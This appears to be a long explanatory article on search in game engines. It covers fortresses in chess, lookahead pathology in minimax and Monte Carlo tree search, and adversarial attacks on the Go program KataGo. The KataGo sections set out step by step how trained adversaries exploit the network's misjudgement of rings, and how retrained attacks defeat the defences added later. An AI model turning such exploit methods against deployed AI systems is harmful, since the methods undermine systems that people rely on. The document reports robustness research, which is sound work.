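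A learned evaluation function might pick up the types by itself. To test this, *Diversifying AI* retrained AlphaZero so that half of its practice games began from the test positions, without giving it the solutions. Success on the Penrose set rose from 3.64% to 96.23% with the same amount of search. It reached 100% when the starting positions also had different fifty-move counts, which let the program experience the draw sooner. (The 3.64% is for a version with a shorter training run. The fully trained AlphaZero in the table got 40.9% right with the same search, and the paper does not explain the size of the gap.)

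Those scores were on positions the program had practised. When the researchers trained it on 36 positions chosen at random and tested it on the other 17, it got 15 right. When they held out Penrose's original position and all its variations, it got 2 of 17. The program had learned particular families of fortress, and little of that carried over to a new family.

The paper's other remedy is to have one network play as a team of ten players. Nine of them earn a training reward for putting their pieces on different squares from their teammates. Each player searches the position separately, and a rule picks one player's answer from the search results. With 100 million playouts, ordinary AlphaZero got 45.3% of the Penrose set right. The team's main player, which trained only to win, got 50.3%, and the team with the selection rule got 49.7%. Training alongside varied opponents seems to have helped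 the main player, but the selection rule added nothing on these positions. At least one player was right on 54.7% of them, and all ten were wrong on the rest.

### Why fortresses are a low priority for Stockfish

Stockfish's developers judge a change mainly by playing the new version against the old one. The announcement of Stockfish 17.1 reports progress as a gain of up to 20 Elo points over the previous release. The developers also use match results to tune numerical settings. According to Fishtest's *Creating my first test*, the guide to the project's testing system, the tuning method plays short matches with a setting slightly raised and slightly lowered, then moves the setting in proportion to wins minus losses. If adjusting a setting makes fortress scores more accurate but doesn't change any results, this method doesn't move the setting in either direction.

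Even a useful change would be hard to detect. If fortress knowledge turned a draw into a win once in every thousand games, it would add 0.0005 points per game, or about a third of an Elo point. With a standard deviation of 0.35 points per game, it would take about two million games for that gain to reach twice its standard error. Any slowdown from the extra code would affect every game and could easily cancel the gain. Tsvetkov conceded that the proposed draw rule would gain no Elo and might lose up to half an Elo point, but argued for it because the scores would look sensible to a human.

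Stockfish has accepted some changes meant to help with fortresses, though Tsvetkov recalls that a patch reducing the score after a long stretch without progress failed its tests. Nicolet (2019), in *Scale down endgame factor when shuffling*, introduced a version that shrinks the endgame part of the score as the fifty-move count rises. Later, when Stockfish used its neural network for close positions and a faster handwritten evaluation for lopsided ones, another patch made it switch to the network sooner in lines without progress. In their note, in NextChessMove's *Detect fortresses a little bit quicker*, the developers call the handwritten evaluation "just bad" in some fortresses.

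In *Why don't engines consider the 50-move rule?*, syzygy (2025) says that, as of November 2025, Stockfish reduced its score by a fraction equal to the number of plies since the last capture or pawn move divided by 212. Every 20 quiet plies take off about 9%, so in a fortress the score should now sink slowly with depth where Rybka's stayed flat, unless the stronger side has spare pawn moves to reset the count. The correction is mild, since a lead of 6.8 pawns still shows as 3.9 after 90 quiet plies, ten short of a draw. In the same thread, Ras (2025) describes a steeper rule in another engine, which starts after 40 quiet plies and cuts the score to about a tenth by the 100th, and calls it more a question of style than of Elo.

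## Can looking further ahead make decisions worse?

Searching deeper barely changes a chess engine's error in a fortress, but in some games it makes the error larger. Don Beal, a computer scientist, found this in 1980 with a simple mathematical model he had built to explain why minimax works. He expected the scores that a search passes up to the root to be more reliable than the evaluation function's own scores, but they were slightly less reliable, a result he called "disappointing" (quoted in Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko, *Search versus Knowledge*).

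Dana Nau made the same discovery independently. Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, describes an infinite class of game trees in which deeper search makes decisions "more and more random". Researchers call this *lookahead pathology*. It differs from the horizon effect, where the deeper search usually finds the better move. (Some language models also do worse when they reason for longer, but not because they pass scores up a game tree.)

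### How minimax can multiply errors

Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018), in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, derive the basic effect in a few lines. A position is won if the player to move can force a win, and lost otherwise. Each position has two successors, and the evaluation function rates each one incorrectly with probability e, independently of the other. A one-ply search classifies a position as won if the function rates at least one successor as good for the player to move.

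- If both moves win, the search goes wrong only when it misjudges both successors, which has probability e².
- If one move wins, the search goes wrong when it misjudges that successor and judges the other correctly, which has probability e(1 − e).
- If neither move wins, a single misjudged successor is enough. The probability is 1 − (1 − e)², or about 2e when e is small.

With e at 10%, these come to 1%, 9% and 19%, compared with 10% for scoring the position directly, without any search. The extra ply reduces the error in won positions and nearly doubles it in lost ones. Any game that both players can win contains lost positions, so Zuckerman and colleagues expect every interesting game to have positions where an extra ply raises the error.

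Whether the errors build up over many plies depends on the mix of positions. Take a tree where every won position has exactly one winning move. Let w be the chance that the search misjudges a won position and l the chance that it misjudges a lost one. Both successors of a lost position are won for the opponent, while a won position has one successor that is lost for the opponent and one that is won. One more ply of search changes the two error rates to

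new l = 1 − (1 − w)²

new w = l × (1 − w)

If both start at 10%, they are about 17% after two plies and above 34% after six. A program that has to choose between a winning and a losing move compares its judgments of the two, and guesses if they are the same. Its chance of choosing correctly is ½ + ½(1 − w − l), which falls steadily:

| Plies searched below each move | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
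|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing the winning move | 90% | 83% | 73% | 64% | 57% | 53% | 51% |

Small errors roughly double with every two plies of search. To offset this, the evaluation function would have to halve its error rate with every two plies closer to the end of the game. If every won position had two winning moves, an error of 10% would shrink below 1% within four plies, but no move in such a game is ever a mistake.

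### A real game where depth hurts

Evaluation functions often get more accurate as a game nears its end, so one might expect that looking further ahead wouldn't make decisions worse in real games. Nau (1982) tested this in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, using a game that Judea Pearl had invented to study the efficiency of search. The board is a grid of squares, each containing a 1 with probability 0.382 and otherwise a 0. One player cuts the board in half vertically and discards one half, then the other does the same horizontally, and they alternate until one square is left. If that square contains a 1, the player who moved last wins. The probability of 0.382 gives both players a reasonable chance of winning, and the evaluation function counts the 1s still on the board.

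Nau looked at positions where one move wins and the other loses. With 15 moves left to play, a one-ply search found the winning move 58.8% of the time, while a 13-ply search found it 50.1% of the time, hardly better than choosing at random. A 14-ply search was always right, because its evaluation of positions one move from the end is exact.

The count became much more accurate toward the end of the game. With three moves left, a one-ply search was right 95% of the time. A deeper search used these more accurate counts and still did worse, because it combined so many of them. Deeper search helped on smaller boards, where accuracy with seven moves left rose from 76% at one ply to 81% at five.

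Nau later proved that if an evaluation function has certain properties, pathology appears in every tree whose constant branching factor (the number of moves in each position) is high enough. The derivation above suggests why. A lost position with b successors looks won if the search misjudges any of them, which has probability 1 − (1 − e)ᵇ. With 35 moves, the average for a chess position, and an error rate e of 10%, that probability is more than 97%. Chess programs play far better than this predicts, so one of the assumptions must fail badly in chess.

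### When neighbouring positions resemble each other

Nau suspected that looking further ahead made decisions worse in Pearl's game because the game assumes that neighbouring positions have unrelated values. In chess, a single move seldom turns a strong position into a weak one, so the successors of a strong position tend to be strong too. Nau built a variant of Pearl's game with this property. A coin toss assigns +1 or −1 to each branch of the tree, and a final square contains a 1 if the numbers along the path to it sum to more than zero. Two positions with the same parent share all but the last branch of their paths, so their values are usually close.

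Deeper search no longer made decisions worse, even though the moves, the winning rule and the evaluation function stayed the same. In a simulation of 3,200 games, accuracy with 14 moves left rose from 87.7% with a one-ply search to 98.1% with a 12-ply search.

Resemblance between positions also affects the errors. Zuckerman and colleagues point out that an evaluation function that is wrong about a position is likely to be wrong about its successors too. If it always misjudges two neighbouring successors together, the search misjudges a lost position with probability e instead of about 2e, so the error no longer builds up with depth. However, the search also misjudges a position with two winning moves with probability e instead of e², so extra depth no longer corrects errors. A fortress is the extreme case, with the same error throughout the tree. If the correlation is halfway between independent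 and fully shared errors and e is 10%, the search misjudges a lost position with probability 14.5%.

Pearl analysed the pathology in 1983 and doubted that chess positions a move apart resemble each other enough to prevent it. He argued that a single bad move can ruin almost any chess position, however good. He thought chess programs benefit instead from blunders that end the game early, because positions just before such an ending are easy to judge correctly and a deeper search reaches more of them.

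Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, compared two evaluation functions in a game program. The first could detect wins only at the bottom of the game tree, while the second could detect them at various levels. Searching deeper with minimax made decisions worse with the first function but not with the second.

### Wrong scores in the right order

Sadikov and colleagues looked for the effect in an actual chess endgame, king and rook against king. A database lists the true number of moves to checkmate for each of its 28,056 positions. They added random noise to these numbers, used the result as an evaluation function, and searched up to 32 plies deep.

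The ending has both features that were supposed to prevent pathology. Neighbouring positions resemble each other, and White can lose the rook within two moves. Deeper search still did not make the scores much more accurate. When the noise was small, the typical error fell slightly, stayed level or rose, and when the noise was large, the error only rose.

White's moves still improved with deeper search. The scores passed up the tree were too optimistic for White because of the selection effect that Sheppard described for chess programs in general. Most of this bias appeared when the search depth went from zero to two plies.

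A bias that shifts every score by about the same amount does not change which move ranks first. After Sadikov and colleagues subtracted this bias, the remaining error fell sharply with search depth when the original noise was small. Their experiment shows a weakness in Beal's original test, which measured how reliable the scores were rather than how good the moves were.

With moderate noise, however, White's play improved only up to a certain depth and then levelled off, and White still took more moves than necessary. With a noise level of five moves or more, White could not give checkmate within the fifty-move limit.

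### Why chess mostly escapes

In *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010), Nau, Luštrek and colleagues combined the rival explanations in one set of simulations. Three factors mattered most: the branching factor (the number of moves per position), the *local similarity* of the tree (how closely the true values of nearby positions agree), and the *granularity* of the evaluation function (how many different scores it can give). Pathology was worst when the branching factor was high and the other two were low.

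Granularity matters because minimax discards high scores on one player's turns and low scores on the other's. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) explains that if there are only a few distinct scores at the start, two remain after some plies, and the search is back in the win-or-loss model above. A large branching factor speeds this up because minimax keeps only one of the scores at each position.

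Chess has a large branching factor, which should make deeper search more likely to worsen decisions. But its evaluation functions give hundreds of different scores, and most moves change the position only a little. On the whole, these two factors outweigh the effect of the branching factor, as shown by the long record of deeper search producing stronger play.

Deeper search still makes decisions worse in some positions of real games. Nau and colleagues tested two chess endgames, in which between 5.5% and 9.2% of positions were pathological, according to Zuckerman and colleagues, although deeper search helped on average. In kalah, an African game of moving seeds around pits, a high enough branching factor made the whole game pathological. The researchers had simplified kalah by fixing the number of moves, removing extra turns and allowing moves from empty pits, so the result may not hold for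 the game as people play it. The 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle for one player, was pathological in 19.7% of positions.

Looking further ahead can make decisions worse even when there is no opponent. In *Thinking Too Much*, Luštrek and Bulitko examine this effect, called pathology, in pathfinding, where a program for a game character or robot looks a limited distance ahead before it moves. Zuckerman and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of pathfinding problems showed some pathology.

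The 2006 version of Rybka, a serious chess engine, played the rook ending worse when it searched 10 plies ahead than when it searched 2. A likely reason is that the deeper search could reach the highest-scoring positions with plies to spare, so lines that wasted a few moves first scored as well as lines that made progress. This mechanism differs from random errors building up, but both can make a deeper search choose worse moves.

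There is also evidence that chess resists pathology even when the evaluations are random. In the forum discussion *Pathology on Game trees*, Koorn cites the *Beal effect*, in which a chess program that uses completely random scores at the end of its search still plays better when it searches deeper. The best of many random numbers is usually higher than the best of a few, so the search favors positions where its own side has many moves and the opponent has few. Such positions tend to be good in chess. Beal later took a more favorable view of minimax, and his doctoral thesis, *The Nature of Minimax Search*, includes the proposition that search produces more reliable values.

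### Stopping the search where it does harm

Zuckerman and colleagues tried to remove pathology with an algorithm that records an estimated error for every score. The algorithm uses a position's direct evaluation wherever that has a lower estimated error than the score backed up from deeper in the search.

In their example, there are two moves at the root. One leads to a position the opponent has lost, and the other to a position the opponent can win with only one move. With an evaluation error of 10%, ordinary minimax misjudges the lost position 19% of the time and the won position 9% of the time. It misjudges the root if it gets the lost position wrong and the won one right, a probability of 0.19 × 0.91, or 17.3%. The new algorithm scores the lost position directly, with a 10% error, which reduces the error at the root to 9.1%.

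On Pearl's game with 11 moves and an evaluation error of 20%, this method made over 20% more correct decisions than minimax at a depth of seven plies. It also beat minimax at every depth tested in the simplified kalah. The method takes extra time because it needs error estimates for positions that alpha-beta pruning would skip. In a game with little pathology, ordinary minimax can search deeper in the same time. The formulas also assume independent errors, which Zuckerman and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

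### Monte Carlo tree search in the limit and before it

MCTS averages the scores beneath a move instead of passing up a single one, so the derivation for minimax does not apply to it directly. Its standard form, UCT, chooses moves much as KataGo does but without a policy network, taking the move with the highest value of

V + c × √(log N / n)

where V is again the average value beneath the move, n its number of playouts and N the total for the position. The exploration constant c sets how strongly the search favours neglected moves.

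Because log N keeps growing, UCT never permanently stops trying any move. According to Nguyen and Ramanujan, Kocsis and Szepesvári showed in 2006 that UCT finds the best move in the limit, and that the total reward lost by trying worse moves grows only logarithmically.

That slow growth becomes a problem when the best move looks bad at first. Suppose c is 1, values run from 0 to 1, and the best move appears half a point worse than its rival. After a million playouts the search has tried it about 54 times, and after a billion about 83 times. If the next move involves a similarly misleading choice, the search has tried the right continuation there about 6 times after a million playouts and about 8 after a billion.

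Each further layer reduces the number again. Coquelin and Munos showed in 2007 that UCT's worst case grows faster than exponentially, using trees in which the best outcome is hidden among exponentially many inferior ones.

Averaging also creates a weakness in ordinary tactical positions. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) used the term *shallow trap* for a position in which a move allows the opponent a forced win within a few plies. Suppose the opponent has 30 replies, of which 29 leave the first player with a value of 0.6 and one wins for the opponent. The average is 0.58, so the move looks fine until the search concentrates on the winning reply. A minimax search deep enough to find the win scores the move as lost at once. Ramanujan and his co-authors argued that UCT tends to misjudge such positions, which are common in chess.

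More playouts should eventually expose a shallow trap, so this error disappears slowly but does not grow with search. Nguyen and Ramanujan designed a new family of artificial games to test whether more search can also make UCT's decisions worse.

### Critical win-loss games

In a *critical win-loss game*, every position is a win for one of the two players. If the player to move is in a lost position, every move loses. If the position is won, one randomly selected move is guaranteed to keep the win, and each of the others loses it with probability γ, the *critical rate*. At γ = 0, no move loses a won position. At γ = 1, every won position has only one winning move, as in the tree with the growing errors above. The critical rate is the same for both players, so the game favours neither.

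Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that, for γ = 1 and a budget of N positions, UCT is pathological if the exploration constant c is at least √(N³ / (2 log N)), even if the evaluation function is perfect. For 10,000 positions, this threshold is about 233,000, while the values to which the exploration term is added lie between 0 and 1. With a constant this large, the values don't affect the search, which visits all moves equally often and fills in the tree level by level.

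When each position has two moves, the share of positions that are good for the player choosing starts at 100% below a winning move and 0% below a losing one. One ply later the shares are 100% and 50%, then 50% and 25%, then 75% and 62.5%. The gap halves with every ply and is about a tenth of a percentage point after ten plies. About half of all the positions in such a tree are in its last level, so the two moves end up with almost the same average, even though every evaluation in the tree is correct.

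The theorem alone has little bearing on practice, since nobody would choose such a constant, but experiments found the same problem at constants far below its threshold. Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games of 50 plies for each combination of settings and gave UCT between 10 and 100,000 playouts. At γ = 1, more playouts led to worse decisions for every branching factor, evaluation function and exploration constant tested. At γ = 0.9, the effect was clearest with many moves per position and a high exploration constant, and at γ = 0.5 it had almost disappeared. Searching deeper with alpha-beta also led to worse decisions in these games, especially at critical rates of 0.7 or more.

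UCT showed hardly any pathology on Pearl's original game. That test covered only small trees, because the whole game had to fit in memory, but it suggests that UCT and minimax do not always fail on the same games.

### How far this applies to real programs

Nguyen and Ramanujan also estimated critical rates in real chess. They generated four sets of about 20,000 positions, 10 or 36 plies into the game, using either random moves or moves chosen from Stockfish's top three. They used a 20-ply Stockfish search to judge which side was winning, then a 19-ply search after each legal move to check whether the move had changed the winner. In about 40 to 50% of the positions, more than nine-tenths of the alternatives to the best move changed the winner. At 36 plies, most positions had a critical rate either below 0.1 or above 0.9.

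This measurement makes the artificial games look closer to chess than they are. It has no category for draws and uses only the sign of Stockfish's score. If a position is worth +0.1 pawns and most moves lead to −0.1, its critical rate is close to 1, although those moves may well all lead to draws. The artificial games also keep the critical rate constant throughout, whereas a chess game can go from a position with one good move to a position with twenty.

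The evaluation errors differ even more. To imitate a chess engine, Nguyen and Ramanujan collected the scores that Stockfish 13 gives, without searching, to won and lost positions. They then gave each position in their games a random score from the matching set. Each score is realistic on its own, but the errors in neighbouring positions are unrelated, whereas real engines make similar errors in similar positions. The earlier work on minimax all found that independent errors encourage pathology. They cannot be the whole explanation, because the pathology persisted even with perfect evaluations when the exploration constant was high.

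AlphaZero and KataGo do not use plain UCT either. Their policy networks direct most playouts to a few moves rather than spreading them evenly as in the theorem. On the test sets described earlier, AlphaZero made fewer errors with a hundred times as many playouts, and KataGo's rating rises with more visits. These averages do not rule out positions where more search leads to a worse move, and the 5.5 to 9.2% found in chess endgames under minimax suggests that some exist.

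Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether searching further makes UCT's decisions worse in any real application. They recommend measuring the quality of its decisions at several search budgets before using it, because a program that does well with 100 playouts may do worse with 10,000.

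## Why does more search not save Go programs from the cyclic attack?

KataGo gets stronger as it searches more positions before each move, and with a few thousand it plays far better than any human. But Wang and colleagues trained a program that beats it in most games, even when KataGo searches ten million positions per move. That program plays Go badly, but it wins by steering the game toward one kind of position that KataGo's network misjudges.

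### Groups, liberties and capture

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a *group*, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player captures an opposing group by filling its last liberty, and then takes its stones off the board. Either player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the rules common in computer Go, a player scores one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point that only their stones enclose.

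A group that encloses two separate empty points, called *eyes*, cannot be captured, because the opponent can never fill both. When two opposing groups trap each other and neither has two eyes, the players race to fill each other's liberties, and the group with more liberties usually survives. Judging such a race therefore depends on counting liberties correctly.

### Training a program to beat one opponent

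KataGo learns by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues used most of the same procedure to train a program, the *adversary*, only to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its internal weights.

The researchers also changed the adversary's tree search. KataGo's own policy network chose KataGo's moves in the tree, so the adversary planned against the replies KataGo was likely to make rather than the best replies. The adversary's network began with random weights and would have lost every game to a strong opponent, so training started against an early version of KataGo that did no search. As the adversary's win rate rose, the researchers switched to later versions and then gave KataGo more search, eventually 131,072 visits per move.

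The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It kept one corner for itself and left a few stones scattered through the areas KataGo had surrounded. KataGo passed while those stones were still on the board, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. KataGo got no points for the empty space around the scattered stones. This adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

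The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games of a rematch. They trained a new adversary against the repaired program, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation, and it found the *cyclic attack*.

### How the attack unfolds

1. The adversary gets a small group onto the board in an area where KataGo is strong. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones link up into a large ring.
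2. The adversary surrounds the ring from outside, so that the ring lies between two sets of enemy stones.
3. The adversary fills the ring's liberties. KataGo could still save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which has few liberties and no way to gain more, but it fails to do so in time.
4. The adversary fills the last liberty and takes the whole ring off the board. The loss is too large for KataGo to recover from.

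For most of a game that it loses to the cyclic attack, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. In some games it swings wildly first, while the adversary's estimate changes more slowly and never gets as close to certainty.

A human would rarely lose this way. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, judge that an amateur could find the right defence virtually every time, simply by capturing the group inside the ring. The adversary also loses to amateurs. *Human games*, a page of game records from the project, describes a convincing win by Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go. (The adversary was at some disadvantage, since its search predicted KataGo's replies and not a human's.)

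People can carry out the attack as well. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer. Pelrine won even after giving the program nine free stones at the start, a head start with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. KataGo with 100,000 visits per move lost to Pelrine too. David Wu, who created KataGo, told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". (Shin Jin-seo's 2–1 win over KataGo in July 2026 is a different matter, since, as 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports, the world's top-ranked player had a two-stone head start and KataGo had at most 20 seconds per move.)

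Two other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the same adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but the adversary loses to novices, so it should not win any games against programs this strong.

### Three attacks at different search budgets

Tseng and colleagues found another attack that works against a later version of KataGo, from December 2023. In this *gift attack*, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to take one back. The adversary has arranged the stones so that the recapture would repeat an earlier position of the whole board, which the rules forbid. So KataGo can't recapture, and one of the adversary's groups that had looked dead survives.

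| Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Passing | no search | 99.9% |
| Passing | 8 | 88% or 15% |
| Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| Cyclic | 1 million | 82% |
| Cyclic | 10 million | 72% |

At 8 visits, the passing attack won 88% of games when the adversary predicted KataGo's replies by simulating its whole search, and 15% when it used only KataGo's policy network. Full simulation multiplies the adversary's computation by the number of visits KataGo uses, so it soon becomes impractical as that number grows.

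The gift attack still works at 512 visits, where KataGo is already superhuman, but it weakens much faster than the best cyclic attacks as visits increase. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes a human who reproduced the gift attack when KataGo was limited to one visit per move, and reports that doing so seems much harder when KataGo searches more.

The cyclic attack weakens slowly as KataGo searches more. When KataGo's search goes from 4,096 to ten million visits, a little over 11 doublings, the adversary's win rate falls by 25 percentage points, or roughly two points per doubling. The adversary used only 600 visits throughout. Giving it more did not help and may have hurt, so its success does not come from looking further ahead than KataGo.

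The results at the two highest budgets come from only 50 games each, with 41 wins at a million visits and 36 at ten million. The true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91% at a million visits and from 58% to 84% at ten million, so these two results alone don't show a decline. The evidence for an overall decline is stronger, because the figure for 4,096 visits comes from 1,000 games, and Wang and colleagues saw the same trend in a separate series at smaller budgets.

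If the attacker's win rate kept falling by about two points per doubling of search, KataGo would need nearly a thousand times more search to win half the games. Ten million visits already take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so each move would take more than a month. But 50 games are too few to support this projection, and the trend may not stay linear. KataGo might defend almost every time once its search reached the capture early enough, or the remaining losses might come from rings that need far more search.

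The decline is also slow compared with how much KataGo usually gains from search. In Elo terms, KataGo's result against the adversary improves by about 460 points over those 11 doublings, or about 40 per doubling. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo's ordinary strength rises by roughly 150 points per doubling. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different ranges of search, and gains usually shrink as search grows. Still, extra visits seem to help KataGo much less against this very weak player than against a strong one.

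### Why the network misjudges a ring

David Wu offered an explanation in the discussion of a LessWrong post, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network at the time was mainly *convolutional*, so in each layer, every point on the board receives information from its immediate neighbours. Information about a distant liberty has to pass from stone to stone through many layers.

A simple way for such a network to count liberties could be for each stone to pass a running total along its group. If a stone receives a count of three from its neighbour to the east and has one liberty of its own, it passes four to the west. In a straight chain with five liberties, a middle stone with none of its own might receive two from one side and three from the other, which gives the correct total of five.

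If the ends of the chain join to form a ring, the messages can travel all the way round. The same stone may then receive all five liberties from the east and again from the west, bringing its total to ten. Further trips round the ring would add more. This overcount makes the ring look safe when it is about to lose a race.

To count a ring's liberties correctly, the network would have to keep track of which ones it had already counted. That would take more of its capacity, and KataGo's training did little to encourage this. Wu estimated that large rings not already safe for other reasons occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so a method that fails on them is almost always right.

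The best evidence for this account comes from edited positions. Wu found that breaking the ring consistently removes the misjudgement, even if the group inside is still completely surrounded. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differ by a single stone, one with a ring and one without. It was similar up to the 25th layer, then differed sharply in a few channels of the 26th. Later training on rings changed those channels in a similar way.

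Wu was over 70% confident that the explanation was broadly right, though perhaps not in its details. In a March 2026 interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he is more cautious about the cause and adds a second rule of thumb that fails on rings. Players can usually tell a real eye from a false one by counting how many of the four points diagonal to it the opponent controls. In a ring, two eyes that look false by this rule can both be real, so the group lives. People also get this wrong at first but learn quickly once someone explains it, whereas the network extrapolates from ordinary groups.

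### Why the search does not correct the network

A search that reaches the capture of the ring gets the right answer, because the rules of Go remove the captured stones whatever the network estimated. Before that point, the network rates nearly all the positions in the tree as won for KataGo, and averaging those ratings doesn't remove an error they share. A capture that would save the ring scores no better than a move on the other side of the board, because the network treats the ring as safe either way.

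The same misjudgement also affects which opponent moves the search explores. If the ring looks safe, moves that fill its liberties seem pointless, so the policy network presumably gives them a low probability.

When several moves have the same value, KataGo's formula divides the playouts among them roughly in proportion to their policy probabilities. Suppose the adversary has to fill several liberties, and the network gives each of these moves a probability of 1%. About one playout in 100 will try the first move, one in 10,000 will reach the second, and one in a million will reach the third. With 4,096 visits, the search tries the first move about 40 times and probably doesn't reach the second. With ten million visits, about 2,400 times as many, it sees only two more of the adversary's moves, reaching the third about ten times and probably not reaching the fourth.

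The 1% is an assumption, and real games are less regular. Once a few playouts find the capture, the search tries the moves leading to it more often. But the example still shows the general pattern. More search helps, but each further step takes many times more of it than the last. Plain UCT can also overlook a shallow trap, but it has no learned policy steering it away from the refutation.

In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of their later work, a commenter called gwern similarly suggested that some attacks push the disaster a few moves past what the network can detect, so the search neglects those lines until it has a very large number of visits. David Wu replied that the gift attack is a blind spot in both the policy and value networks, not a horizon effect, and that search fixes it more easily because it is only two or three moves deep.

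Wu guesses that the gift attack works because the network has overgeneralized. The rule against repeating a position almost never affects the best move, and the shape used in the attack often appears in ordinary games where the gift does no harm. When Wu changed the version of the repetition rule, the network's predictions for these positions stayed the same. A search that plays out the two or three moves finds that the recapture is illegal, because it can only make moves the rules allow. For the passing attack, the search only has to look at a pass and the adversary's answering pass, which ends the game, and then score the result by the rules.

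So the attacks differ mainly in how many neglected moves the search has to play before the rules prove the network wrong, and a large ring can require many.

### Training KataGo against the attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the cyclic attack was already under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as players found other kinds of ring. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, with KataGo using only 32 visits per move.

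Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks. It won 47% of 400 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, and 17.5% of 40 games against KataGo with 100,000 visits. It still used a ring, but slightly differently.

Tseng and colleagues tested two later KataGo networks. A retrained adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 network when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and 27% when it used 65,536. Wu added positions from that attack to the training data, and the same adversary won only 3% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits. Another retrained adversary, which builds a larger, oblong ring, won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its whole training took about 9% as much computation as KataGo's.

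The second defence automatically alternated between training KataGo and training the adversary for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. With 16 or more visits, the new KataGo usually beat every adversary from earlier rounds. But the last adversary still won 59% of games against the last KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

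All nine adversaries attacked rings. The rings differed in size, position and especially the group inside them, but a human would find them all about equally easy to handle. The training also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. The original 2022 network beat the final defended network in 66% of games when each used 4,096 visits.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board within a single layer. This should have helped if the weakness came entirely from passing information between neighbouring points. They trained the program from scratch on its own games, and at 32,768 visits it played at about the level of the best humans. A retrained adversary won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo's convolutional networks,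 won 2.5% at 512 visits.

This result is evidence that convolution is not the only cause. Another likely cause is that rings are rare in self-play, so a program that plays only against itself may never have its misjudgment of them corrected. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better, and their transformer had far less training than KataGo.

### Inference-compute robustness

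Tseng and colleagues propose three standards for a robust Go program. It should not lose through mistakes that a human would avoid, and training an adversary that can beat it should take a lot of computation. The third standard, *inference-compute robustness*, is about how well the program can correct its own mistakes when it has more time. They define it as how quickly the program's win rate against an adversary rises as its search budget grows. The program's overall robustness is set by the adversary against which its win rate rises most slowly.

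For comparison, they played each program against a copy of itself fixed at 512 visits. Each defended program needed more search to beat its strongest adversary than to beat the copy, although the copies of KataGo are superhuman at 512 visits and the adversaries are poor players.

The table below lists the cyclic attacks with results at two search budgets. The last column shows the change in win rate, converted to Elo points per doubling of KataGo's search.

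| KataGo version | Adversary's win rate with less search | With more search | KataGo's gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million | about 40 |
| December 2023, hand-made positions | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | about 70 |
| May 2024, hand-made positions | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | about 35 |
| Nine rounds, last adversary | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | about 30 |
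| Nine rounds, separate adversary | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | about 270 |

Measured in Elo, each doubling of search helps the May 2024 network about as much as the undefended one. Each doubling lowers the adversary's win rate by nearly five percentage points against the May 2024 network and by two against the undefended one, but much of that difference comes from the starting win rates, because a rate near 100% drops only a few points even when the Elo change is large. The defences lowered the adversaries' win rates at a given search budget, but they did not clearly make extra search more useful against the strongest retrained adversaries.

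The adversary in the last row is an exception. Tseng and colleagues trained it separately, using less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the defended program. It also attacks a ring, but eight times as much search almost entirely defeats it. A human could stop it by not filling in the last liberty of the ring. How easily search removes an error about a ring therefore depends on the position the adversary has found.

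Defending against a known attack takes much less computation than finding a new one. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defence. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest making programs robust either by producing many different attacks faster or by using training methods that generalize from a few rings to the rest. They also see a warning for AI systems in messier settings than Go, including language models.

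### Newer networks

In *ResTNet*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined convolutional and transformer networks by alternating their layers. They trained one such mixed network and one purely convolutional network on a million games between strong human amateurs. Each network then played the original cyclic adversary 30 times from each of 24 openings that already contained a ring. The adversary won 70% of its games against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one.

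That large improvement came without any special training on rings. But the adversary had not trained against either network. KataGo's defences had also done well against old adversaries and then lost to new ones, so the 24% is a poor guide to how the mixed network would do against an adversary trained to beat it.

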